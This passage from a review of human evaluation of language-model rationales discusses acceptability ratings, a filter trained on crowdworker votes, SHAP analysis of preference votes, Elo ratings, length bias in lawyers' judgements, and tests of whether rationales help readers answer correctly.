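| Grammar | 0.31 | 3,750 |
| Generality | 0.25 | 3,750 |
| Relevance (support for the label) | 0.22 | 2,943 |
| Factuality | 0.17 | 2,958 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 | 1,761 |
| New information | 0.05 | 3,750 |

All six correlations are statistically significant, but with this many ratings even a very weak one would be. The researchers conclude that no single attribute fully explains what people accept, and that acceptance does not depend only on surface features. The first conclusion is safe, since even grammar accounts for only about a tenth of the variation (0.31 squared). However, the order of the attributes in the table, with grammar first and new information last, is not a reliable ranking of what people care about.

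One reason is that the correlations mix differences between the five sets with differences between explanations in the same set. CoS-E's explanations were the least grammatical and the least acceptable, which alone produces a correlation even if grammar doesn't affect acceptability. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a correlation of about 0.28 between grammar and acceptability, assuming the two are unrelated within each set. The same calculation gives about 0.22 for generality and 0.01 for new information. The correlations for grammar and generality therefore mostly reflect the poor quality of CoS-E's explanations.

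Brassard and colleagues had GPT-3.5 improve the fluency of some explanations without adding content, which allows a more direct test of grammar. The share of CoS-E explanations that raters called well written rose from 34% to 72%, but the average rating rose only from 1.89 stars to 2.06. In COPA-SSE, another dataset of short explanations, the share rose from 45% to 82% and the average rating from 2.38 to 2.81. Better grammar seems to raise ratings a little, but not enough to make up for missing content.

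Other features of the study probably made some correlations too low:

- **Conditional questions.** On CommonsenseQA, workers judged relevance only for explanations with new information. Vacuous explanations, which probably include many of the unacceptable ones, are missing from that correlation. The one for amount leaves out irrelevant explanations too.
- **A best value in the middle.** "Enough" information is better than either "not enough" or "too much". A rank correlation only detects a relation that keeps rising or falling. If workers accepted 80% of explanations with enough information and 20% of those with too little or too much, and the two faults were equally common, the correlation would be zero.
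- **Little variation.** Workers called nearly all of GPT-3's explanations grammatical, so grammar could hardly explain why they accepted some and rejected others. Krippendorff's alpha for grammar on GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations was -0.01, although the workers almost always agreed.
- **Noisy ratings.** Because acceptability came from a separate run, the two answers in a pair will often have come from different people.

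Noise matters most for new information, where alpha ranged from -0.14 to 0.42 across the five sets. Random error in two ratings multiplies the correlation between them by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the reliability were 0.1 for new information and 0.4 for acceptability, even a perfect correlation would be measured as only √(0.1 × 0.4), or 0.2. The observed correlation of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that people don't value new information.

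In Brassard and colleagues' data, new information was the best predictor of the overall rating. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the star rating from the other criteria. New information accounted for 58% of the model's predictive power, factuality for 20%, unnecessary information for 9% and good writing for 7%. Several differences from the earlier study could explain this result. Five people rated each explanation and the researchers used the majority answer, which reduces noise. The same people gave the stars and judged the criteria, so a good overall impression may have influenced both. New information also had four levels, from "none" to "ample", while most of the other criteria were yes-or-no questions, and a finer scale gives a model more information.

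### A filter trained on yes-or-no votes

For many uses, a developer needs only one explanation that nearly everyone will accept. GPT-3 could often write one, but someone had to pick it out from several candidates. All three workers accepted its first explanation for 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5% of the sentence pairs. Wiegreffe and colleagues generated four more per item by choosing words partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Workers unanimously accepted fewer of these, 25.1% for the questions and 11.3% for the pairs. But at least one of the five explanations was unanimously accepted for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the pairs.

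The researchers trained a filter to predict whether people would accept a candidate rationale. They collected three yes-or-no votes on each of five candidates for about 1,240 CommonsenseQA questions and 1,250 sentence pairs, or nearly 19,000 votes per task. They then trained T0-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters, on these votes, giving it the item, its gold label and a candidate. In training, a candidate counted as accepted if at least two of the three votes were yes. In the test on 250 new items per task, the filter's top-ranked candidate for each item counted as a success only if all three workers had accepted it.

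| How the explanation was chosen | CommonsenseQA | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| By a filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| By GPT-3's own probability | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| By the full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Ceiling (items with any unanimously accepted candidate) | 82.0% | 52.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, the filter beat GPT-3's own probability by about 20 questions out of 250, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the ceiling. The filter also led on the separate validation questions and on the sentence pairs, so its lead is probably not a fluke of the test questions. The version given only the explanation did much better than chance, so acceptability depends partly on features a reader can see without knowing the question.

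A filter could also learn the preferences of the workers who trained it. To check this, the researchers collected votes on the sentence pairs from people who had not taken part before. The filter succeeded on 35.0% of the pairs by these votes, compared with 31.6% for GPT-3's probability, so about half of its lead remained. All the workers lived in five English-speaking countries, and people elsewhere might accept different explanations.

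Collecting three votes on each training example instead of one made little difference. A filter trained on one randomly chosen vote per explanation reached 57.4% on CommonsenseQA and 38.5% on the sentence pairs. Researchers with a fixed budget might do better to collect single votes on more explanations, at least for training.

The filter's choices are further evidence about what people value. On the 156 CommonsenseQA questions where the filter rejected GPT-3's most probable explanation, workers rated the replacement on the full set of criteria. The share with new information rose from about 55% to 85%, and the share whose new information was relevant rose from about 75% to 95%, while the share that was grammatical fell from about 100% to 90%. A filter trained only to predict acceptance therefore selected explanations that were somewhat less often grammatical but much more often contained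 new information, the reverse of what the correlations would suggest.

But an explanation can be poor even when every worker accepts it. In one sentence pair, the first sentence describes an officer standing to the left of a large structure, and the second describes an officer enjoying coffee in a shop. The filter chose an explanation that an officer "in a structure standing to one side" is not the same as one enjoying coffee in a shop. All three workers accepted this explanation, although it wrongly puts the officer inside the structure and barely explains the contradiction.

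### Filtered explanations against the datasets

Wiegreffe and colleagues also repeated the pairwise votes with the filtered explanations. GPT-3 won 70.1% of the votes against ECQA and lost 19.9%, whereas the unfiltered vote had been even. Its share against CoS-E rose to 93.5%. On e-SNLI, it hardly changed, perhaps because the filter had replaced only 36% of the explanations there. GPT-3 won 43.2% of those votes and the crowdworkers won 49.9%.

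Alpha for the ECQA vote fell from 0.4 to 0.05, which looks as if the workers were guessing. Part of the reason is that lopsided votes lower alpha. Expected agreement is roughly the sum of the squared shares of the possible answers, and actual agreement is the expected figure plus alpha times the remainder. If the three outcomes count as separate categories, the results are:

| Vote | GPT-3's share | Expected agreement | Alpha | Actual agreement |
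|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, unfiltered | 78.9% | 65% | 0.5 | 82% |
| CoS-E, filtered | 93.5% | 88% | 0.25 | 91% |
| ECQA, unfiltered | 45.7% | 42% | 0.4 | 65% |
| ECQA, filtered | 70.1% | 54% | 0.05 | 56% |

On CoS-E, alpha halved although the workers agreed more often than before. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar effect with language models as annotators: they agreed often on one category, but kappa was low because the labels were so unbalanced. But on ECQA, actual agreement fell as well, so the lopsided vote is not the full explanation. The workers mostly preferred GPT-3 but barely agreed on which questions were the exceptions.

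The overall result is still reliable, since the margin of error on GPT-3's 50-point lead is about 6 points. But nobody could use these votes to identify the questions on which ECQA's explanation is really better.

### Agreement on narrower questions

Annotators agree more when the question is more specific. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to predict which of two responses people from a given country would prefer. The training data included rationales that explained a person's preference through ideas from psychology, such as personality traits or moral values. Two annotators who knew these ideas well each rated 600 rationales on a five-point scale. A 1 meant the rationale did not use the assigned idea or contradicted the description of the person, a 3 meant it used the idea correctly but superficially, and a 5 meant it used the idea accurately and in detail.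 The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.61 for human values to 0.71 for morality.

This is well above the alphas of 0.40 and 0.50 for acceptability on Wiegreffe and colleagues' test items, but the annotators answered a different question. A rationale can use a theory of personality accurately and still be wrong about why the person preferred the response, and the rubric doesn't cover whether readers would find it convincing. The study had only two annotators, both with specialist knowledge, so it doesn't show how much ordinary readers would agree.

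Crowdworkers can agree closely too. In Brassard and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.87 when raters judged which answer an explanation supported, but 0.44 for new information and 0.40 for factuality. It was 0.61 for the overall star rating, so a broad question does not always produce low agreement. The researchers had picked 28 raters from 700 applicants and clarified the guidelines after trial rounds. The explanations being rated also ranged from nonsense to very good, which makes agreement easier.

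### Time and pay

Wiegreffe and colleagues aimed to pay about $15 an hour and set the price of each task by how long workers took in the first round.

| Task | Typical time | Pay | Pay for three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise choice | 30 seconds | $0.12 | $0.36 per pair |
| Full set of criteria for one explanation | 1 minute | $0.25 | $0.75 per explanation |
| Acceptability of five explanations | 35–39 seconds | $0.20 | $0.12 per explanation |

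At these rates, all the acceptability votes for CommonsenseQA cost about $745, before the platform's fees. Judging an explanation also costs less than writing one. Brassard and colleagues paid $0.25 for rating an explanation on eight criteria and $0.89 for a task in which workers wrote a careful explanation, both at about $20 an hour. This supports Wiegreffe and colleagues' proposal to have a model write the explanations and people only approve or reject them.

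But an acceptability vote takes only seven or eight seconds, which is long enough to notice that an explanation is vacuous or off the point but not to look up a doubtful fact. Developers also can't learn from the votes what is wrong with a rejected explanation. They can combine the methods by collecting acceptability votes on every explanation and applying the full criteria to a sample, much as the researchers did when they checked the filter's choices.

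### Explanations of answers the model got wrong

In an appendix, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared ratings of GPT-3's explanations for items it answered correctly on its own and items it got wrong. Every explanation was for the gold label. Workers accepted about 75% of the explanations both for the 127 CommonsenseQA questions GPT-3 got right and for the 123 it got wrong. For the sentence pairs, they accepted about 45% when GPT-3 had been right and 55% when it had been wrong.

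Ratings on some of the other criteria did differ depending on whether GPT-3 had answered the question correctly. On CommonsenseQA, workers found the new information relevant in about 85% of cases when GPT-3 had been right and 65% when it had been wrong. They also rated explanations somewhat more factual when it had been right, though explanations contained more new information when it had been wrong. These differences are too small to predict whether the model would have chosen the answer it was explaining.

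GPT-3 could therefore write equally acceptable explanations whether or not it would have chosen the answer itself. The researchers conclude that the explanations are not faithful enough for real use, and warn that they could lead people to trust a system without good reason. Strictly, the experiment did not test faithfulness, since GPT-3 had not chosen the answers it explained. The researchers also point out that GPT-3 may have learned facts supporting the right answer even when it chose another. A more direct test of the danger to users would be to have GPT-3 explain its own wrong answers and measure how often people accepted the explanations.

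Tests of faithfulness usually change something and observe how the model responds. *RFEval* (2026), for example, gives reasoning models altered reasoning and examines what they write next. People still help check the results, but they answer narrower questions, such as which answer a passage supports (kappa 0.92) and whether it identifies a flaw (0.70).

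## Which qualities explain people's preferences

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) argue that a win or loss doesn't show what makes one rationale better than another, and that a preference may not reflect the rationale's quality at all. They tried to explain people's votes by scoring chatbot responses on twelve qualities, training a program to predict people's preferences from those scores, and calculating how much each quality contributed to the predictions.

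The researchers took the twelve attributes from earlier work, including the studies behind REV and MaRio and Wiegreffe and colleagues' criteria.

| Attribute | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the model's actual computation or the evidence given supports the rationale |
| Hallucination | Whether it brings in information that is not in the source |
| Repetition | Whether it needlessly repeats itself |
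| Informativeness | Whether it adds relevant details |
| Plausibility | Whether it sounds right, true or not |
| Self-consistency | Whether its steps agree with each other |
| Source consistency | Whether it agrees with the question |
| Grammar | Whether it is clear and free of mistakes |
| Arithmetic accuracy | Whether its calculations are right |
| Conciseness | Whether it is as short as it can be without losing information |
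| Completeness | Whether it explains every necessary step |
| Correctness | Whether all its steps and answers are true |

The raters saw only the text, so the faithfulness scores can only reflect how well the evidence supports the rationale.

### The votes and the responses

The votes came from two collections that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better response. Many of the questions do not require reasoning, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the mathematical and logical ones, which left 1,367. MT-Bench is a fixed set of questions with follow-ups, and experts voted on the responses.

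Li and colleagues say they kept MT-Bench's general and mathematical reasoning questions, 80 in all. But 80 questions is the whole benchmark, which has ten in each of eight categories, including writing and roleplay. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Some of the "rationales" in this half of the study were therefore probably not explanations.

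Each response also contained both an answer and the reasoning for it, so a user could prefer a response simply because it got the sum right. This could not happen in Wiegreffe and colleagues' votes, where both explanations supported the same answer.

### Why the researchers set ROSCOE aside

Li and colleagues first scored the responses with ROSCOE, a family of 18 automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, designed most of the scores to work without a reference rationale. They compare the steps with the problem and with each other:

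- **Alignment with the problem.** A language model turns each step and each sentence of the problem into a vector. For each step, ROSCOE takes the cosine similarity c to the closest sentence in the problem and rescales it to (1 + c)/2. Three steps with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 get 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, and their average, 0.80, is the "faithfulness" score.
- **Similarity of whole passages.** One score compares the entire reasoning with the entire problem. Another looks for a step that closely resembles an earlier one, which suggests repetition.
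- **Contradiction.** A model trained to label sentence pairs, as in e-SNLI, estimates the probability that two statements contradict each other. The score is 1 minus the highest probability found, so one clear contradiction is enough to sink it.
- **Language.** GPT-2 measures how predictable the wording is, and a classifier estimates whether each step is grammatical.

ROSCOE's "faithfulness" therefore measures how close a rationale stays to the problem, not what led the model to its answer. It can also penalize useful outside knowledge. In one problem, Shelley is visiting the city with the famous market where they throw fish, and the question is whether she will be near the Pacific at the weekend. GPT-3 wrote that a city with a famous market "could be anywhere in the world". This stays close to the problem's wording but overlooks the fact that the market is in Seattle. A step that supplied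 this fact could well score lower.

Golovneva and colleagues tested the scores on reasoning by language models in which five expert annotators had marked errors. They measured agreement with Somers' D, which they applied to pairs of texts where one has the error and the other doesn't. D is the share of pairs that the score orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. The best ROSCOE score reached between 0.535 and 0.824 depending on the dataset, which means it ordered about 77% to 91% of the pairs correctly if there were no ties. On a set of school mathematics problems, the best ROSCOE score was 0.638, compared with 0.256 for BLEURT. These figures overstate how well all the metrics perform, because each is the highest over several types of error. Results were higher, from 0.79 to 1.00, on reasoning that the researchers had damaged on purpose.

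The scores also mean different things on different datasets. A cut-off of about 0.95 separated repetitive reasoning from the rest on one dataset, but on another it would have marked almost everything as repetitive, including undamaged texts.

Li and colleagues found ROSCOE's scores noisy and very sensitive to style. ROSCOE also requires text divided into steps, which chatbots do not always produce. The researchers therefore had three language models score each response on all twelve attributes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash used a scale from 0 to 1, while OLMo 2 32B, an open model, used 0 to 10 because it was more reliable with whole numbers. Higher scores were always better, so a high score for repetition means little repetition. The paper's three first authors also scored a random sample, and the researchers averaged their three scores.

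### Dividing a prediction among the attributes

Li and colleagues predicted the votes with LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree splits the data with questions such as whether the correctness score is above 0.8. Trees can capture combinations that a simple correlation would miss, such as conciseness helping only when the answer is right. But a model with many trees is hard to interpret, so the researchers used SHAP to find which attributes mattered.

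*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the attributes. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the attribute scores one at a time, and credits each attribute with the resulting change in the prediction. Because these changes can depend on the order, it averages them over all possible orders.

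Suppose the predictor gives a typical response a 50% chance of being preferred. The prediction rises to 70% if the only input is that the response is correct, to 60% if the only input is that it is complete, and to 90% if the input includes both facts.

| Order | Credit to correctness | Credit to completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness first | 20 points | 20 points |
| Completeness first | 30 points | 10 points |
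| Average (SHAP value) | 25 points | 15 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 40 points, exactly the distance from 50% to 90%. With M attributes, the value for attribute i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other attributes, |S| is the number of attributes in S, and f is the prediction when the predictor knows only the attributes in the brackets. The first factor is the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before i. Twelve attributes have about 479 million orders but only 4,096 subsets, so the sum is manageable.

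Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to divide a prediction that meets three conditions. The parts must add up to the prediction, a missing attribute must get nothing, and an attribute's share must not fall if the model changes so that the attribute contributes at least as much as before. Li and colleagues ranked the attributes over a dataset by averaging each one's absolute SHAP values. The signs of the values show whether high scores pushed the predictions up or down.

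### What predicted the votes

The researchers ran the analysis eight times, once for each combination of dataset and scorer (three language models and the authors), and listed the five most influential attributes each time. Counting over the eight lists gives the following:

| Attribute | Lists where high scores helped | Lists where high scores hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 8 | 0 |
| Completeness | 7 | 0 |
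| Informativeness | 5 | 2 |
| Plausibility | 5 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 3 | 2 |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 3 | 0 |
| Source consistency | 0 | 2 |
| Faithfulness, repetition, self-consistency | 1 each | 0 |
| Grammar, hallucination | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people's preferences depend strongly on correctness, plausibility and completeness. The evidence is good for correctness and completeness but weaker for plausibility, which appeared in five of the eight lists, when an attribute placed at random would appear in about three. Plausibility was in all four lists for Chatbot Arena, once in first place and twice in second, but in only one of the four for MT-Bench.

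Informativeness and conciseness often mattered, but in no consistent direction. On MT-Bench, informative responses did worse by GPT-4o's and OLMo's scores, and better by Gemini's and the authors' scores. Concise responses did worse by GPT-4o's scores and better by Gemini's and OLMo's. The three language models scored the same responses, and the votes were the same, so the disagreement must come from the scores or from how the predictor used them. The direction could also change with the dataset. By Gemini's scores, concise responses did worse on Chatbot Arena and better on MT-Bench.

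The negative results for source consistency are stranger because, taken literally, they mean that people preferred responses that contradicted the question. More likely, the predictor was using this attribute to adjust for others that overlap with it, or was fitting noise in a small set of questions.

Grammar appears in none of the eight lists, although it was the quality most strongly correlated with acceptability in Wiegreffe and colleagues' data. Chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes, so grammar could hardly have decided many votes.

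### Whether these are people's reasons

The attributes overlap, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. A response with a wrong calculation is also incorrect, and probably less plausible to anyone who notices. In the earlier example, suppose instead that correctness and plausibility always go together, so that learning either one raises the prediction from 50% to 80% and then learning the other adds nothing. Whichever comes first gets all 30 points, so averaging over both orders gives each a SHAP value of 15. A third, unrelated attribute worth 20 points would then rank above both. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes this dilution as a general problem with averaging over orders.

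In the same example, plausibility would still get half the credit if voters cared only about correctness. *Feature Importance* (2023) shows that a Shapley value, the quantity on which SHAP is based, can be large for a feature that has no functional relationship with the outcome. So although plausibility ranks near the top, voters may have cared only whether the response was right. Some of the credit given to correctness could also come from voters who trusted whatever sounded right.

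An example from Li and colleagues shows how closely the scores can move together. Two chatbots failed to solve an algebra problem. The preferred response worked through several steps to a wrong answer, and GPT-4o gave it 1.0 on all twelve attributes, including correctness. The other response only restated the problem. It scored between 0 and 0.2 on six attributes, including correctness, completeness, plausibility and informativeness, so this pair can't show which of the six affected the preference. It scored 1.0 on the other six, since a text that attempts no answer contains no contradictions, invented facts or unnecessary words.

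GPT-4o and the other two models each gave all twelve scores in a single reply, so a good overall impression could easily have raised every score. If a model mistakes a confident but wrong solution for a correct one, its "correctness" score partly measures how convincing the response is.

Even with perfect scores, SHAP values would describe how LightGBM reached its predictions, not why people voted as they did. The two match only if the predictor is accurate and relies on the same qualities as the voters. Li and colleagues do not report how often it predicted the right preference, and SHAP would produce a top five even for a predictor barely better than guessing. No predictor could match every vote, because people disagree about one pair in five, according to Zheng and colleagues. Voters may also have cared about something missing from the list, such as tone or layout, and the predictor would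 then rely on whichever listed attribute correlated with it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that repairing such problems requires causal reasoning, which the scores and votes alone cannot supply.

Li and colleagues' own scores are a useful check on the language models, and correctness and completeness were in the top five with these scores too. But the three raters had chosen the attributes and knew what the study was about. They did not measure how well they agreed with each other, so a reader cannot tell whether "plausibility" meant the same thing to all three. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and recommend a larger, more varied group of raters.

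### Ratings for separate attributes

Li and colleagues also used the attribute scores to rank the chatbots, with a rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, had already applied Elo ratings to votes between language models. If model A has a rating of R_A and model B a rating of R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

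After each vote, A's rating changes by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

In the site's first table, Vicuna-13B ranked first with a rating of 1169 and Koala-13B was second with 1082. The formula gives Vicuna an expected score of 0.62 against Koala. With K set to 32, a win for Koala would lower Vicuna's rating by 32 × 0.62, or about 20 points, and raise Koala's by the same amount, leaving them at 1149 and 1102. A win for Vicuna would raise its rating by only 12 points, because Vicuna was already expected to win.

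Elo ratings change after every vote, so they depend on the order of the votes. If two models start at 1000 and each wins one vote against the other, the winner of the second vote finishes about three points ahead. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that individual Elo calculations for language models are volatile and recommends checking how robust a ranking is. *Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2023) reports that its organizers switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which gave much more stable ratings. This model uses essentially the same formula as Elo for the chance of winning but fits all the votes at once.

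To rate models on each attribute, Li and colleagues used the language models' average score instead of the human vote, so the response that scored higher for conciseness, for example, won the contest on conciseness. The results broadly resembled the ranking from human votes, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1 in the top three places on both datasets, though their order varied. But Claude-v1 did badly on repetition, and on MT-Bench GPT-3.5-turbo beat GPT-4 on self-consistency and arithmetic accuracy. All three models are from 2023 and long outdated, so the results are useful only as a demonstration of the method.

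A developer could use such a profile, unlike an overall rating, to decide what to fix. However, the method turns graded scores back into wins and losses, the format the researchers had criticized, so a win by 0.95 to 0.94 counts as much as a win by 1.0 to 0. The surprising result on arithmetic also depends on language models' ratings, and one of those models had given full marks to a wrong solution. Recalculating the sums with a program would be a better test.

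### The case for simple comparisons

Li and colleagues recommend replacing plain votes with separate scores for each attribute, but a later experiment on legal work gives a reason to keep the votes. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge texts for 30 tasks such as analysing a motion or revising an indemnification clause. The texts were legal work products rather than rationales, but the question of how to elicit a judgement is the same.

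The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write texts for each task at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", on six dimensions including depth, precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer saw one text from each level. Some lawyers compared the three texts in pairs, while others scored each text on a rubric, a checklist of 2 to 26 criteria that experts had written for that task. The researchers then tested how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

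| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

(The 54.2% counts tied rubric scores as half right.)

The gap between the correlations looks larger than the gap between individual judgements because pooling helps votes much more than rubric scores. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 votes per task. If every vote independently had a 67% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than nine times in ten. Extra rubric scores cannot help in this way if the rubric gives points for the wrong things. When two texts of different quality were scored on the same criterion, they got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. Yang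 and colleagues acknowledge that different rubrics might have done better.

Comparing two texts took about 40% as long as scoring one on a rubric, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly as texts are added. At these speeds, scoring ten texts would take 47 minutes and comparing all 45 pairs would take 86. Comparing only some of the pairs can also produce a ranking, though a less certain one.

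A more serious problem is that the better texts were nearly always longer. Someone who always chose the longer text would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. To see how much length mattered, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker texts to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again, and the share in which they preferred the excellent text fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

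Yang and colleagues assume that length helped the excellent text before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards. On this assumption, length accounts for half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. Length was therefore associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-point lead over chance, and other differences with the remaining 7.0 points. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 57% for the share due to other differences. It also does not show that the lawyers were biased, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

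The most experienced lawyers, those with 20 years or more, also matched the intended order least often, in 55.7% of comparisons. Their rubric scores matched it 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. They may have been less impressed by length, or had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt. Either way, matching the intended order is an imperfect measure of the ability to recognize good work.

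Yang and colleagues suggest keeping a rubric's criteria as guidance for evaluators while they compare texts, without asking them to add up points. A comparison alone yields only a preference, whereas a rubric can show where a text fell short and lets other people check what the evaluators were measuring. Li and colleagues' analysis is compatible with this approach, since they too treated people's choices as the standard and used the attributes to interpret them.

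The length experiment is also a more direct way to find out why people prefer a text, because the researchers changed one feature and asked the same people again. Brassard and colleagues had tested grammar in a similar way, and researchers could do the same for Li and colleagues' attributes, for instance by removing a necessary step from a correct rationale or inserting a false step that sounds right. If people kept choosing the version with the false step, this would show that plausibility matters to them apart from correctness. SHAP cannot establish this when the scores for the two attributes rise and fall together.

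## Whether convincing rationales help people answer correctly

People can prefer a rationale, or call it acceptable, without learning anything from it. A more direct test is to have them answer a question, read the rationale, and answer again. This resembles a simulatability test with human readers, except that their answers are compared with the correct answer rather than the model's.

Joshi and colleagues ran this test on rationales from GPT-3 and two sizes of T5. They avoided e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA because people already did better than models on such tasks, so a rationale had little to teach them. Instead they used StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions and the science questions in OpenBookQA. Five crowdworkers answered each question before and after reading, and the researchers took the majority answer each time. They then put each rationale in one of three categories:

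- **Useful:** the majority was wrong before reading and right afterwards.
- **Not useful:** the majority was wrong after reading, whatever it had answered before.
- **Unsure:** the majority was right both times, so the rationale may have made no difference.

| Rationales | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, all three models | 17.83% | 35.00% | 47.16% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3 | 20.30% | 25.76% | 53.93% |
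| StrategyQA, T5-3B | 18.12% | 35.15% | 46.72% |
| StrategyQA, T5-Large | 15.06% | 44.10% | 40.82% |
| OpenBookQA, all three models | 15.26% | 54.88% | 29.85% |

The researchers often describe the "not useful" rationales as misleading, but that category also includes questions people got wrong both times. One question is whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is no, but according to the rationale, the two have recorded together and Atkins is known as a good friend. A reader who had answered "no" might switch to "yes", and one who had answered "yes" would probably keep that answer. The rationale would have misled only the first reader, and the published figures do not separate the two cases.

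For the same reason, they don't show whether the rationales raised accuracy overall. After reading the rationales, the majority was right on 65.0% of the StrategyQA items ("useful" plus "unsure"). Before reading them, it was right on the 47.2% in "unsure" and an unknown part of the 35.0% in "not useful". Accuracy rose by 17.8 points if the rationales never turned a right majority into a wrong one, but it didn't rise if they did so on 17.8% of items.

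Some rationales also count as "useful" by chance. If people guessed at random both times on yes-or-no questions, a quarter of the rationales would qualify. Many first answers probably were close to guesses, since agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.18 before they saw a rationale. Afterwards it was 0.24 for T5-Large's rationales and 0.47 for GPT-3's.

A model that answers well does not necessarily write helpful rationales. T5-Large had the highest accuracy on StrategyQA, 67.0% against 60.0% for GPT-3, but also the largest share of "not useful" rationales. Joshi and colleagues measured the association for individual items with Theil's U, the proportion of the uncertainty about one variable that disappears when the other is known. Knowing whether the model had answered correctly removed only 3.5% of the uncertainty about a rationale's category. This is surprisingly little,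 because a rationale for a wrong answer should often lead people to that answer. Noise in the majority votes may partly explain the low figure. BERTScore did no better, with an association of 0.041 on a different coefficient that also runs from 0 to 1.

No single quality of the rationales predicted whether people would answer correctly. Among pairs of qualities, good grammar combined with a leaked answer raised the odds of a correct response most, but the estimate was very uncertain.

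### Whether readers learned anything they could reuse

Someone who copies a leaked answer gets the question right but may have learned nothing. Joshi and colleagues therefore tested readers on three kinds of related question:

- **Rephrased:** "Was Iggy Pop named after his father?" becomes "Was Iggy Pop's name derived from his father?"
- **Counterfactual:** The same facts lead to the opposite answer. The Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, so the answer to whether it is bigger than Disneyland is no.
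- **Similar reasoning:** A question about whether fruits rich in vitamin C can be bad for health becomes one about oranges.

GPT-3 wrote these questions and crowdworkers checked them. People answered each one, read the rationale for the original question, and then answered the new question again. Useful rationales generally raised people's accuracy, while "not useful" ones often lowered it.

After reading a model's rationale, people answered 72.3% of the rephrased questions correctly if the rationale had been useful for the original question, and 24.3% if it had not. This result is nearly circular, because a rephrased question has the same answer as the original. The counterfactual questions are a better test, since copying the original answer would be a mistake. People answered 68.2% of these correctly after useful rationales and 39.3% after the others, which suggests that useful rationales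 gave them facts they could apply. On questions with similar reasoning, the difference was smaller, at 45.7% and 38.5%.

The researchers built an automated score, GEN-U, on this test. It replaces the human reader with two small T5 models, one that sees only the related question and one that also sees the rationale. Each related question gets a score:

- 1 if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it
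- 0 if it is right both times
- -1 if it is wrong with the rationale

A rationale's GEN-U score is the most common score among its related questions. If five questions score 1, 1, 0, -1 and 1, for example, the rationale scores 1. GEN-U had an association of 0.227 with the human categories, much higher than the 0.035 for the model's accuracy, but more than three-quarters of the uncertainty about those categories remained unexplained.

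Joshi and colleagues then trained T5-Large to write rationales with higher GEN-U scores. The share that people found useful rose from 15.06% to 17.01%, and the "not useful" share fell from 44.10% to 40.20%. On the 458 test questions, that is about 9 more useful rationales and 18 fewer "not useful" ones. The model also answered about 9 fewer questions correctly. If the results before and after training were independent samples, the margin of error would be about 5 points for the rise in useful rationales and 6 for the fall in "not useful" ones, so both changes could be due to chance. The true margins may be somewhat smaller because the questions were the same both times.

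### How rationales change the appeal of right and wrong answers

In Joshi and colleagues' test, each rationale supported whichever answer the model had chosen. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, controlled for this by having GPT-4o argue both for and against the same answers. They used the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions, 50 from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQa, a dataset about social situations. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer on the grounds that a bedroom is quiet and private, and against it on the grounds that people in many households share their bedrooms.

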